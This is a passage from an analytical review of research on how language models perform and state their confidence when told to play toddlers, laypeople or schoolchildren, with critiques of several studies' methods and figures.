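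The prompts also vary more than expertise. Only the layperson prompt describes just a lack of training. The young child is also overconfident and muddled, and the toddler holds a specific false belief. If the toddler scores lower than the layperson, the cause might be the age, the false belief, or the silliness of the sentence, which could make a joke answer more likely. An experimenter could separate these by adding a four-year-old with no stated beliefs and an adult who thinks that the moon is made of cheese. If the adult scored as low as the toddler, age would explain little of the toddler's low score.

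In every condition, the system prompt also told the model that it was "a very intelligent assistant", which conflicted with playing a toddler. A model that kept answering correctly in that role may have been following this instruction instead, so it's hard to call its correct answers a failure of role-play.

The experiment also doesn't separate confident mistakes from hesitant ones, the two outcomes that matter most for calibration. Basil and colleagues did not record confidence. Agreement across their 25 repetitions could substitute for it, but the published measures count only how often the correct answer came up, for example in every trial or in a majority of them. A simulated toddler that always chose the same wrong letter would therefore score the same as one that chose at random among the wrong letters.

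The results also do not fully support the report's conclusion. Basil and colleagues write in the opening that low-knowledge roles "often" reduce accuracy, but in the takeaways they write that these roles "consistently decreased performance across multiple models" and did more harm the less knowledge they implied. The toddler prompt comes closest to this pattern, with losses in four of six models, while the layperson and child prompts fit it less well. On MMLU-Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash lost accuracy as a toddler and as a layperson, but Basil and colleagues do not list a loss for the young child, who should fall between the two. On GPQA Diamond, the young child prompt raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score. *Stop Telling AI Who to Be*, Wharton's summary for business readers, contains the same tension in a single paragraph, which says that less assigned expertise means worse output but also that the layperson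 effect "varied by model".

Roles that showed no significant effect may still have one. The interval around the one reported gain extends almost seven points on either side. If the other comparisons on GPQA Diamond were about as precise, a role could lower a model's accuracy by four or five points without the result being significant. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the toddler prompt usually lowers accuracy in these models, but the size and order of the other effects remain uncertain.

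### Does accuracy follow education?

Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, used prompts that defined six roles by level of education. The lowest role was an uneducated person, and the others were people with primary school, middle school, high school, college and graduate education. They gave these roles to nine open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, on 27 tasks covering factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

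They measured whether the scores came out in the expected order with Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of roles:

τ = (pairs in the expected order − pairs in the reverse order) / all pairs

τ ranges from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for a perfect order. Six roles make 15 pairs, so reversing one pair gives a τ of (14 − 1)/15, or 0.87. The researchers resampled each model's answers 10,000 times and counted a result only if its interval excluded zero.

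In the largest Llama and Gemma models, accuracy often rose roughly in line with the stated education level, with a significantly positive τ on 51% to 88% of the tasks. The smaller models in those families, and all the Qwen models, mostly showed no significant relationship. So a stated level of schooling can affect accuracy without any mention of mistakes or false beliefs, but only in some models.

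Across all nine models, each extra level of education raised accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points. That comes to about 3.5 points over the five steps from uneducated to graduate, though the graduate role didn't fit the trend. Real people at those two levels would differ far more on exams that include university-level law and chemistry. Kendall's τ depends only on the order of the scores and not on the size of the gaps, so a model could get a τ of 1 even if its uneducated character passed an engineering exam.

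The persona's expertise had similarly small effects. Accuracy rose by 0.2 points with each step from an unrelated expert to a related one to an expert in the task's own field. It rose by 0.8 points with each step toward a narrower specialty, such as from mathematics to abstract algebra to groups and rings. On most tasks, how closely the expert's field matched the task made no significant difference to a model's score. This fits the Wharton finding that matching the expert to the question doesn't generally help, and it makes the much clearer ranking in Salewski and colleagues' experiment look less typical.

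Irrelevant details sometimes mattered more than schooling. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also gave the models a name or a favourite colour, and in the worst cases accuracy fell by almost 30 points. Depending on the model, the worst name or colour had a significant, usually harmful effect on 14% to 59% of tasks. These figures come from the worst of twelve names or six colours, so they overstate the effect of a typical one, but names and colours also lowered accuracy on average.

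When a model scores lower in the role of a toddler, some of the drop may come from adding any personal description, rather than from simulated ignorance. Basil and colleagues compared the toddler role with no role. A second comparison, with a role such as "Your favorite color is green", would show how much of the drop was specific to the toddler role.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues then tried telling the models to match the knowledge level of the role. This did not consistently make accuracy follow education or expertise, and often made it worse. The least successful versions had the model answer with no role and then revise its answer in character. The researchers suspect that the first answer anchors the revision. This would be especially damaging for a low-expertise role, since the model has to replace a correct answer it has already given with a worse one.

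### A stated age in newer models

In *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built ten browser-based tasks modelled on the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children, a standard IQ test, and told six newer models to act as children aged 7, 10, 13 and 16. GPT-5.4 earned 53% of the available points as a seven-year-old, 49% at ten, 46% at thirteen and 52% at sixteen. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best as a ten-year-old.

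These totals aren't strictly comparable across ages, because the test starts older children on harder items. They also combine tasks a model could do perfectly at any age with tasks it could barely do at all. GPT-5.4 repeated strings of digits perfectly at all four ages, but never scored above 15% on a block-arranging task. A low score on the blocks isn't evidence of good role-play if the model does no better when playing a teenager. The digit task is more informative. By the norms for real seven-year-olds, GPT-5.4's working memory score was equivalent to an IQ of 180.

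The researchers had more success when they replaced the bare age with detailed limits on vocabulary, memory and reasoning, derived from the speech and writing of real children. With these limits, GPT-5.4's total score rose from 41% for ages 6 to 8 to 50% for ages 15 to 17, and the other three proprietary models also tended to score higher at older ages. The two open models changed little. Some of the improvement may not be role-play in the usual sense, because one of the limits removes or adds noise to information that the model would otherwise carry from one page to the next. If the digits are removed, the model doesn't have to pretend to forget them. Even so, the limits worked unevenly. For the youngest group, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the digit task fell to 47%, while GPT-5.4 still repeated every string correctly.

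## How confident a model says it is as an expert or a layperson

Basil and colleagues recorded what simulated laypeople and toddlers answered but not how sure they were. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, measured accuracy and stated confidence when models played experts, laypeople, and adults of different ages, races and genders. (This is a different Xu from the Xu who writes about competence leakage.) Their main tests used three models from 2024: Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The multiple-choice questions covered physics, chemistry and biology, with high-school and college questions from MMLU and expert questions from GPQA.

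Xu and colleagues gave each model ten questions at a time and made two separate requests. In one, they asked for ten answer letters and no explanation. In the other, they showed the model the same ten questions and asked it to estimate how many it could answer correctly, from 0 to 10, without answering any. An estimate of 7 counts as 70% confidence. They call this method answer-free confidence estimation (AFCE). It gives one figure for the whole set, so it can't show which questions the model is unsure about.

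### Experts and laypeople

To compare a role with the default model, the researchers adapted a measure from Don Moore and Paul Healy, who studied how people rate themselves against others. Overplacement is the role's overconfidence minus the default model's:

overplacement = (C_role − A_role) − (C_self − A_self)

C is stated confidence, A is accuracy, and "self" means that the model has no role. Suppose a model gets 60% of the questions right whatever role it plays. It estimates 70% for itself, 90% for an expert and 35% for a layperson:

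expert: (90 − 60) − (70 − 60) = +20 points

layperson: (35 − 60) − (70 − 60) = −35 points

A negative score is called underplacement. Accuracy is the same throughout this example, so it cancels out, and each score is the role's confidence minus the default model's.

The real results followed this pattern. All three models overplaced experts and underplaced laypeople, while their accuracy barely changed between roles. GPT-4o and Llama 3 also underplaced a "randomly chosen person", while Claude 3's estimates for that role were roughly balanced. The layperson role therefore looks underconfident relative to the score the model gets when playing it. The steady accuracy is broadly in line with the Wharton report, where the layperson prompt significantly lowered accuracy in only some models.

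However, the prompt gave the model a role only when asking for answers, beginning "You are a" and naming the role. When asking for confidence, it described a third person, A, an expert or a layman in the subject, and told the model to estimate how many questions A could answer "after considering A's ability". So when the model gave the low figure, it was predicting a layperson's score rather than playing a layperson.

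That makes the underconfidence much harder to interpret. Skilled non-experts with full use of the web get about 34% on the full set of GPQA questions, so an estimate of 35% for a layperson on questions like these would be reasonable, perhaps even generous. In the example, the layperson's score is −35 because the formula compares this estimate with the 60% that the model got while supposedly playing a layperson. If real laypeople scored 35% on the test, the estimate would be exactly right. Using their accuracy in the formula would give −10, all of it from the default model's overconfidence about itself.

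The experiment therefore gives good evidence that these models predicted laypeople would know less than experts, but didn't answer accordingly when told to be laypeople. It doesn't show how confident a simulated layperson would say it was in its own answers. Because the models took expertise into account when predicting but hardly at all when acting, the experiment also gives some support to the proposal in *HACHIMI-II* that a model should predict a student's behaviour in the third person instead of acting it out.

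### Age, race and gender

The demographic experiment avoids this mismatch because both requests addressed the model as the character. Each prompt combined a race, a gender and an age group, and the model either answered ten questions or estimated how many "you" could answer correctly. The four races, three genders and four age groups made 48 possible characters. The youngest were 18 to 24, so the experiment included no children.

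Accuracy again changed little, and most of the variation came from stated confidence. Llama 3 and Claude 3 were underconfident in every demographic group. Both were more underconfident when playing women than when playing men or non-binary people. They were also more underconfident when playing people aged 18 to 24 or over 55 than when playing people aged 25 to 55. GPT-4o's results were nearly the same for every group.

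Xu and colleagues contradict themselves about how confident models are in Asian roles. In the introduction, they write that an Asian role is more confident than roles of other races. In the results, they report that Llama 3 was more underconfident in Asian roles, and Claude 3 in White and Asian ones. In the conclusion, they also list Asian roles among those that make most models underconfident. The introduction is probably wrong, since the results and the conclusion agree, but it would be unwise to cite either claim without checking the underlying data.

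Not every model becomes underconfident in a human role. GPT-4o was an exception, and Gemma 2 9B and Mixtral 8x7B had higher confidence relative to accuracy in all the demographic categories. The demographic measure is confidence minus accuracy. Unlike the overplacement score, it doesn't subtract the default model's own gap, so some of the underconfidence may come from asking for confidence separately rather than from the role. Differences between groups are safer to interpret because the researchers asked every group in the same way.

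Newer models show a similar gap between what they report about themselves and what they do. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 frontier models' answers to psychological questionnaires with their behaviour on four tasks. Assigning a persona made the questionnaire answers more stable but did not make the models' behaviour match them. The questionnaires covered personality and intentions, not exam scores, so the parallel with confidence is loose.

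### How much does asking separately help?

Xu and colleagues also recommend AFCE for reducing overconfidence in models that haven't been given a role. They report that it lowers GPT-4o's average expected calibration error (ECE) by 58.4% compared with an ordinary prompt that asks for an answer and a confidence together, but that figure appears to belong to Claude 3. They list nine ECEs per method for each model, one for each subject and level, and the averages printed for GPT-4o match Claude 3's nine results, and vice versa. The table gives averages recalculated from the individual results.

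| Model | Answer and confidence together | Ten answers and an estimate together | AFCE | Reduction from first column to AFCE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 23.2 points | 17.9 points | 13.2 points | 43% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.2 points | 38.7 points | 13.8 points | 58% |
| Llama 3 70B | 27.0 points | 24.7 points | 14.5 points | 46% |

The mix-up can also understate AFCE's advantage. For GPT-4o, the claimed advantage over a prompt that asks for several guesses with probabilities is 15.3%, but the corrected figure is 39%.

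The second column is the better comparison for judging the effect of separating the requests, because there the model also gave a single estimate for ten questions but answered them in the same reply. Compared with this method, AFCE lowers the ECE by 26% for GPT-4o, 41% for Llama 3 and 64% for Claude 3. Separating the requests seems to help, although the size of the improvement varies widely between models.

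The gains are largest on hard questions. On expert physics, GPT-4o's ECE falls from 43.4 points with the ordinary prompt to 21.1 with AFCE. On college biology, where Llama 3 and Claude 3 get about 90% right, their ECEs rise from 1.4 and 4.2 points to 17.1. The researchers acknowledge that AFCE can cause underconfidence on easy tasks. AFCE may therefore work partly by lowering confidence in general, which improves calibration where a model is overconfident but worsens it elsewhere. GPT-4o's estimates did follow difficulty more closely with AFCE, but Llama 3 and Claude 3 gave fairly similar estimates however well they did.

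In a small test on 100 open-ended questions from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, GPT-4o got 36% right. Its confidence estimate averaged 78% when it also had to answer the questions in the same reply, and 25% when it didn't. The ECE reported for the second case, 6 points, must be wrong if the other figures are right, because an ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which is 11 points here.

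Smaller models can remain far too sure even with AFCE. Gemma 2 9B got 34.4% of the expert physics questions right and estimated 71.7%.

### Accuracy and confidence inside the model

Based only on models' replies, Xu and colleagues suggest that models use different processes to answer questions and to estimate confidence. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for evidence of this in the internal activity of three families of small open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They did not ask the models to play a role.

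At each layer, a model represents the text as a long list of numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to predict something. Its weights define a direction in the space of possible lists. Miao and Ungar trained one probe to predict how often a model would get a question right in 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it would state. On new questions in Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy, and the second explained up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

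The researchers compared the two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity was below 0.04 at every layer. In case comparing a single pair had missed a connection, they also compared sets of ten directions for each quantity, and found the sets almost as far apart as random ones. Activity that predicts a correct answer is therefore of very little use for predicting how confident the model will say it is.

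The confidence direction also affects how confident the model says it is. When Miao and Ungar added it to the activity of Llama-3.1-8B, or subtracted it, average stated confidence on a set of mathematics problems ranged from 18% to 86%, compared with 45% with no change. They then used the accuracy probe to choose how much to add or subtract for each question, which reduced the ECE on these problems from 14.9 to 3.7 points for Llama, from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen and from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral. They describe the improvement as four- to sevenfold, but by these figures it ranges from 3.4-fold to 10.6-fold.

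Their results are also relevant to AFCE. In Qwen, they found the directions that separate high from low confidence and those that separate high from low accuracy. The cosine similarity between the two reached +0.26 when the prompt asked only for a confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when it also asked for a solution. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that working on a problem interferes with judging it.

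The written solution can't explain this effect, because the combined prompt asked for the confidence before the solution, and the researchers recorded the activity at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. If the effect is real, it must come from the instruction to solve the problem or from some other difference in the wording. The effect still supports the practical advice to ask for confidence in a separate request.

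These findings make it plausible that a role could change a model's stated confidence without changing its accuracy, as the demographic roles did in Llama 3 and Claude 3. A prompt might shift activity along the confidence direction and have little effect on the accuracy direction. The layperson result doesn't require this mechanism, though, because a model that predicts a low score for person A may simply be using what it has learned about laypeople.

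The accuracy probe also may not detect a model's knowledge of its own abilities. It makes its prediction before the model answers, so it might be detecting how hard the question looks. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, raise this problem for other experiments. In one, models had to predict labels derived from their own internal activity, and classifiers given only the input text did just as well. Singh and colleagues conclude that current evidence doesn't establish that models monitor their own internal states.

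*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* reaches a more favourable conclusion about models' self-knowledge. Like research on animals, it avoids self-reports and tests whether a model can use its confidence strategically. Frontier models released since early 2024 show increasingly strong evidence of doing this on factual and reasoning questions. The disagreement is partly about what counts as self-knowledge, since a model could do well on these tests by recognising hard questions. This matters for role-play because a question that looks hard to the default model isn't necessarily one a layperson would get wrong.

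Training a model to predict its own accuracy doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict their accuracy on factual multiple-choice questions before answering them. On questions close to the training material, the predictions tracked the models' real accuracy. In other subjects, they tracked how consistently a model chose the same option. A model trained this way might therefore report high confidence for a simulated layperson who says "oxygen" every time, although the study didn't test role-play.

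### Whose answer is it?

Stated confidence also depends on whether the conversation presents the answer as the model's own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) put the same answer in either the user's turn or the model's own turn, then asked six open models how likely it was to be correct. On MMLU, average confidence was 15.8 to 26.8 points higher when the answer was in the model's turn, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. For GPT-5.2, the difference was 7.6 to 22.2 points.

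The researchers placed all four options in the assistant's turn, one after another, so the models had not necessarily chosen these answers, and three of the four were wrong. Since only one option can be correct, a consistent model's confidence in the four should add up to 100%. With the answers in the assistant's turn, the average total ranged from about 198% to 315%, again depending on the measure. With the answers in the user's turn, it was still too high, at about 135% to 243%.

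Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call the effect an "ownership bias" and suggest that a model treats an answer as reliable because it would otherwise have produced a different one. The label fits the result, but in the version that asked for a percentage, the wording of the question changed along with the position of the answer. The question was about "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other, which could account for some of the difference. The effect also appeared on other tests, including mathematics problems and questions about common misconceptions.

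Post-training worsened calibration more than the chat format did. With confidence measured by the probabilities of the answer letters, post-training raised the expected calibration error (ECE) by an average of 13.1 points, and adding the chat format raised it by another 2.7. This complicates role-play because the models that reliably follow role prompts are usually post-trained.

An experimenter who asks a simulated layperson "How sure are you?" after it answers may therefore get an inflated number that has little to do with laypeople. The wrong answer is already in the assistant's turn, and the model gives high ratings to answers there, even ones it didn't choose. AFCE avoids this because the model estimates its confidence with no answer in the conversation. To measure the role's effect, the experimenter would have to ask the default model the same way, with its answer also in the assistant's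 turn.

### Current models and their own abilities

The overplacement formula uses the default model's estimate of itself as its baseline, and that baseline seems to have changed since 2024. The models in the AFCE study mostly overestimated themselves on hard questions. Newer models often underestimate themselves, at least when asked about their knowledge or abilities in general.

*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Nie, 2026) tested models on dated facts about the American economy, such as past share prices and central bank decisions. GPT-5 answered 76% of a controlled set correctly but claimed to know only 38%. It correctly answered 61% of the facts it said it didn't know, compared with about 27% expected by chance. These figures imply that it was right about nearly all the facts it claimed to know, so its claims were informative but greatly understated its knowledge. Adding a past date to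 the prompt removed most of the claims to know and left accuracy unchanged. This resembles an underconfident layperson more closely than the expertise experiment does, because here the prompt changed what the model said about its own knowledge.

*LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026), posted on 5 December, reports quick experimental results on how well the latest models judge their own capabilities. The models estimated their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, and recent models guessed too low. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Haiku 5.5 gave themselves similar scores, although they belong to different tiers of the same family and, according to Hong's 2026 article *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Fable 5.2 is one of the two models at the top of the index.

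The models barely changed their estimates when Variengien let them search the web and write code to test themselves. Most of the changes came from working out their training cutoff and inferring that they must be a later model. Without a system prompt to tell them, they could identify their model family but not their tier or version. Variengien suggests that a model's self-assessment comes more from descriptions of earlier models in its training data than from its own performance.

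An estimate of a benchmark score isn't the same as an estimate of how many of ten visible questions one can answer, and a model could be poor at the first and good at the second. But a low baseline would change the overplacement scores even if the roles had exactly the same effect. Suppose the model in the earlier example estimates 40% for itself instead of 70%, and everything else stays the same:

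expert: (90 − 60) − (40 − 60) = +50 points

layperson: (35 − 60) − (40 − 60) = −5 points

The layperson's underplacement almost disappears, even though the model's estimate for the layperson hasn't changed. Anyone repeating the experiment on current models should therefore report confidence and accuracy separately for each role, as well as the combined score.

### The missing experiment with children

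No study seems to record the answers, stated confidence and token probabilities of a model playing a child. Three studies come close. Xu, Wen and colleagues recorded answers and confidence, but their youngest character is 18. They also used token probabilities to measure Llama 3's confidence, but only when it had no role. Milička and colleagues simulated children from the age of one and counted correct answers and replies of "I don't know", which don't show how sure a child is when it does answer. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, six models stated their confidence in recognising a teenager's text, but none played the teenager. GPT-4o, Gemini and Grok tended to be more confident when they were wrong, so a model's confidence about what young people write isn't a safe guide either.

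Recording all three would help explain a wrong answer. Suppose a simulated four-year-old says that plants take in oxygen and that it is "90%" sure. If "oxygen" has a token probability of 95%, the model strongly favours that answer for this character. If the probability is 30%, with the rest spread over "water", "air" and "carbon dioxide", the model is choosing among several replies, and the stated 90% may only be part of its imitation of how a small child talks. The experimenter would need to keep the role prompt in place when requesting both the answer and the confidence, and to ask some of the simulated children for their confidence before they answered and others afterwards.

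## Simulated fifth-graders compared with real pupils

Balog and Bakken's human data can be used to judge how closely a simulated child matches real pupils in accuracy, but not in confidence. The data contain 71,789 answers from 2,359 Norwegian pupils aged 8 to 11. Each pupil read some of 156 texts, about seven in a 45-minute session, and answered questions about them from a set of 750. The questions were multiple choice, true-or-false or checkboxes, and a checkbox answer counted as correct only if the pupil ticked exactly the right boxes.

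The researchers divided the classes into two halves. They used one half as the target for the simulations and the other to measure how much two groups of real children differ. For each of the 1,198 pupils in the target half, they created a simulated pupil who answered the same questions. The role prompt gave the model the text and one question, and asked it to answer as a typical fifth-grader who might sometimes be wrong.

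| Who answered | Average score | Distance from the pupils' score distribution (JSD) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Real pupils, target half | 68.7% | – |
| Real pupils, other half | 66.1% | 0.006 |
| Random guessing | 37.8% | 0.518 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 95.6% | 0.634 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.8% | 0.646 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.6% | 0.679 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 97.2% | 0.713 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 0.732 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 98.5% | 0.773 |

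When Balog and Bakken rewrote the prompt in Norwegian for two of the models, the models' scores fell by only 0.3 points, so the language of the prompt wasn't the problem. The task differs from the exams in earlier sections because the answers are in the text. To imitate a child, the model has to read less well than it can, rather than hide facts a child wouldn't know.

### Why random guessing came closer

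The last column of the table gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which measures how much two distributions differ. Here P is the distribution of the real pupils' scores, Q is the distribution of the simulated pupils' scores, and M is an equal mixture of the two:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

KL(P ‖ M) = Σᵢ P(i) log₂ [P(i) / M(i)]

P(i) is the share of real pupils whose scores fall in band i. The JSD is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

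Suppose 30% of real pupils have low scores, 40% have middling scores and 30% have high scores. If every simulated pupil has a high score, the JSD is 0.49. If 80% of a group of guessers have low scores and 20% have middling scores, the JSD is 0.26, because they overlap with the real pupils in two bands instead of one.

In the experiment, a pupil answered about 30 questions on average, so luck spread out the guessers' scores, and many overlapped with weaker readers' scores. The models' scores were bunched near 100%. But the guessers' average was 30.9 points too low, while the models' averages were 26.9 to 29.8 points too high, so guessing was slightly worse by that measure. The JSD depends on how much the distributions overlap, not on how far apart they are. The comparison shows how narrow the models' range of scores was, but not that guessing is a good model of a child reading.

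### Asking for weaker answers

A more explicit prompt helped one model but not the other. Balog and Bakken told two models that the pupil was a below-average reader who got 65–70% of the questions right and made mistakes on the harder ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite came within 7.3 points of the real average. Llama 3.3 70B largely failed to follow the instruction and stayed 27.7 points away.

Prompts that specify a school grade have equally uneven effects. In *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) tested 11 models on 489 multiple-choice questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), an American assessment that publishes how many pupils chose each option. They placed the models on the same scale as pupils in grades 4, 8 and 12 with the Rasch model, a standard formula in educational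 testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty, which the researchers estimated as ln[(1 − p)/p], where p is the share of pupils who answered correctly. The average pupil has an ability of 0. If 80% of pupils answer a question correctly, its difficulty is about −1.39, and someone with an ability of 1 has a 92% chance of getting it right. The researchers then converted each model's ability into a percentile, so an accurate simulation of the average pupil would score 50.

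In fourth-grade reading, o3-mini scored at the 99.3rd percentile with no role and at the 99.9th when told to act as an average fourth-grader. With the same role, Qwen2.5-7B fell from the 98.2nd percentile to the 5.2nd, just above the 4.1 for random guessing. In mathematics, GPT-3.5 Turbo was close to average as a fourth-grader and a twelfth-grader, at about the 45th percentile, but scored at only 11.7 as an eighth-grader. No combination of model and prompt was close to average in both subjects and all three grades. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) cites a similar result for more than 20 models, whose scores did not consistently match the low, average or high proficiency they were told to simulate.

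The most detailed of the three grade prompts tells the model to consider first whether an average pupil in that grade is likely to answer correctly. If so, the model should give the right answer, and if not, the wrong answer that pupil would most likely choose. This prompt changed the scores the most, and it brought the model closest to average in 14 of the 22 combinations of model and subject.

But the procedure would fail even if the model understood pupils perfectly. Suppose 60% of pupils get each question on a test right. The model would correctly judge every time that the average pupil is likely to succeed, so it would score 100%. If only 40% did, it would score zero. Kang and colleagues' idea of allowing a correct answer only with a certain probability avoids this problem.

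Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, used a much more forceful description after finding that a single sentence about above- or below-average ability made no difference to the output. Their final prompt described a middle-school student who makes careless arithmetic errors, lacks confidence, counts on fingers and gets anxious, and it instructed the model to make realistic mistakes. They wanted to test whether models would follow an instruction to do badly, not to reproduce real students. Seven models answered 100 word problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. Each model then reviewed its answer and revised it to fit the role better, a step called self-refinement.

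| Model | No role | Low-performing student | After self-refinement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| o1 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0% | 74.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-4o | 97.6% | 79.3% | 74.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96.6% | 92.0% | 90.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.6% | 79.3% | 49.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.7% | 75.0% | 75.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.0% | 46.3% | 46.0% |

Senthil Kumar and colleagues write in their introduction that most models' accuracy fell by less than 5%, but by these figures only three of the seven had drops that small. The other four lost between 12 and 29 points before any self-refinement. But the effect was fragile. When the prompt also gave the student's race, Claude's accuracy as a low-performing student rose from 74% to between 88% and 90% for each of three races.

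The researchers also had GPT-4o rate how much each model's reasoning differed between a low-performing and a high-performing student, from 1 (no contrast) to 3 (strong contrast). o1 scored 2.7 despite getting 99% right in both roles. As the weaker student, it hesitated and made mistakes, then often corrected itself before the final answer. A character like this sounds much less confident than its accuracy warrants. Because the researchers asked for hesitation in the prompt, the experiment doesn't show that the model associates weak students with doubt. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) noticed that simulated pupils with lower skill levels hedged more, with phrases such as "I guess", but they did not measure confidence either.

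### Do more capable models simulate worse?

Balog and Bakken argue that greater capability makes a simulation less faithful. In their data, GPT-5.4 was further from the pupils than GPT-4o-mini, and Gemini 3.7 Flash was further than Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. But the average scores within these pairs differed by only 1.6 and 1.3 points, while every model scored at least 26.9 points too high. With only six models, this is weak evidence for a general rule.

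Senthil Kumar and colleagues' results count against a strict version of the claim. o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both got 99% right with no role, but when they were given one, Claude's accuracy fell to 27% and o1's didn't change. Some of the evidence in favour of weaker models is also coincidental, because the model's own ability happens to match the pupils'. In Srivatsa and colleagues' experiment, Llama 2 13B was close to the average eighth-grader in mathematics before it was given a role.

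Acquaye and colleagues offer a better test, because they looked at which questions the simulated pupils missed. They had ten open models play classes of up to 300 pupils at four skill levels, using 631 NAEP mathematics questions. For each question, they compared the shares of simulated and real pupils who answered correctly. The correlation reached 0.78 for Gemma 2 27B in grade 12, and 0.82 when they averaged three Gemma models. For Qwen2.5-32B, which is better at mathematics, it was only 0.51 to 0.62.

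Acquaye and colleagues conclude that models that do poorly on the questions simulate struggling students better. The model family seems to matter at least as much. Without an assigned role, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B answered 81% and 83% of the questions correctly, but Llama's correlations were 0.42 to 0.44 and Gemma's were all above 0.70. Within the Gemma 2 family, the larger model did as well as the smaller one in grade 4 and better in grade 12. A model that can't solve a problem won't solve it while playing a child, but the problems it fails may not be the ones children find hard.

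The same experiment complicates the proposal in *HACHIMI-II* to have models predict students' behaviour instead of acting it out. When Acquaye and colleagues asked models directly what percentage of pupils would answer a question correctly, their answers barely correlated with the real percentages. Role-play predicted these percentages much better, even though the individual pupils it simulates are often too capable.

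### Limiting what the model can remember

Balog and Bakken's remedy is to take information away from the model, so that it has less to hold back. They call the system a Cognitively Bounded User Simulator. It works in two steps:

1. The model reads the text as a fifth-grader and writes down a limited number of facts from it, without answering anything.
2. The system removes the text. The model then receives a question and its own list of facts, and answers as a fifth-grader using only that list.

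In the first version, single-pass reading, the model writes down at most four facts before it sees any question. The limit comes from a psychological estimate that adults can hold about four items in working memory, and children of this age no more. In the second version, targeted scanning, the model sees the question first and keeps at most two facts that seem relevant. Two is the fewest that lets it combine information from different parts of a text.

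One text describes unusual New Year's traditions, and one question about it is which colour of underwear to wear in Brazil to wish for love. After single-pass reading, the model may have kept four facts about other traditions. It then has to guess among yellow, red and green unless it learned the custom in training. With targeted scanning, it can usually find the answer in the sentence about Brazil.

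The next table gives the results for both versions. The correlations compare how often real and simulated pupils got each question right. A value of 1 would mean the simulated pupils' success rates rose and fell exactly in line with the real pupils' rates.

| Model | JSD, single pass | JSD, scanning | Correlation, role prompt only | Correlation, single pass | Correlation, scanning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
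| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.170 | 0.467 | 0.326 | 0.377 | 0.417 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.122 | 0.418 | 0.315 | 0.355 | 0.415 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.093 | 0.475 | 0.241 | 0.301 | 0.455 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.086 | 0.470 | 0.290 | 0.304 | 0.454 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.188 | 0.618 | 0.255 | 0.224 | 0.397 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.120 | 0.668 | 0.246 | 0.236 | 0.285 |

Single-pass reading brought the average score to within 3.1 to 12.9 points of the real pupils' average and made the score distributions much closer too. The lowest Jensen-Shannon divergence, 0.086, was still about 14 times the divergence between the two halves of the real pupils. Targeted scanning left the average 22.6 to 28.1 points off, but it gave every model its highest correlation.

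Those correlations are still low. The other half of the real pupils reached 0.895, and random guessing reached 0.409, which is higher than any model reached with the role prompt alone or with single-pass reading. Guessing probably does this well because a guesser gets half the true-or-false questions right and very few checkbox questions, which were also the hardest for children. Scanning beat random guessing in four of the six models, but only narrowly in two of those.

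The limit doesn't seem to work by imitating what a child would remember. Balog and Bakken had two models write down twelve facts, then kept four at random, and the results were about as good as when the models chose the four themselves. They accept that their evidence supports only the narrow claim that restricting the amount of information makes the results more like those of real pupils. The approach suits reading tests better than tests of general knowledge, where the answer is in the model's weights and there is no text to remove.

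### Missing the same questions

Balog and Bakken tested whether matching the average is enough. They took two models' answers from the ordinary role prompt and randomly changed correct ones to wrong ones until the average matched the real pupils'. For Llama 3.3 70B, this meant changing about 29% of its correct answers, regardless of question difficulty.

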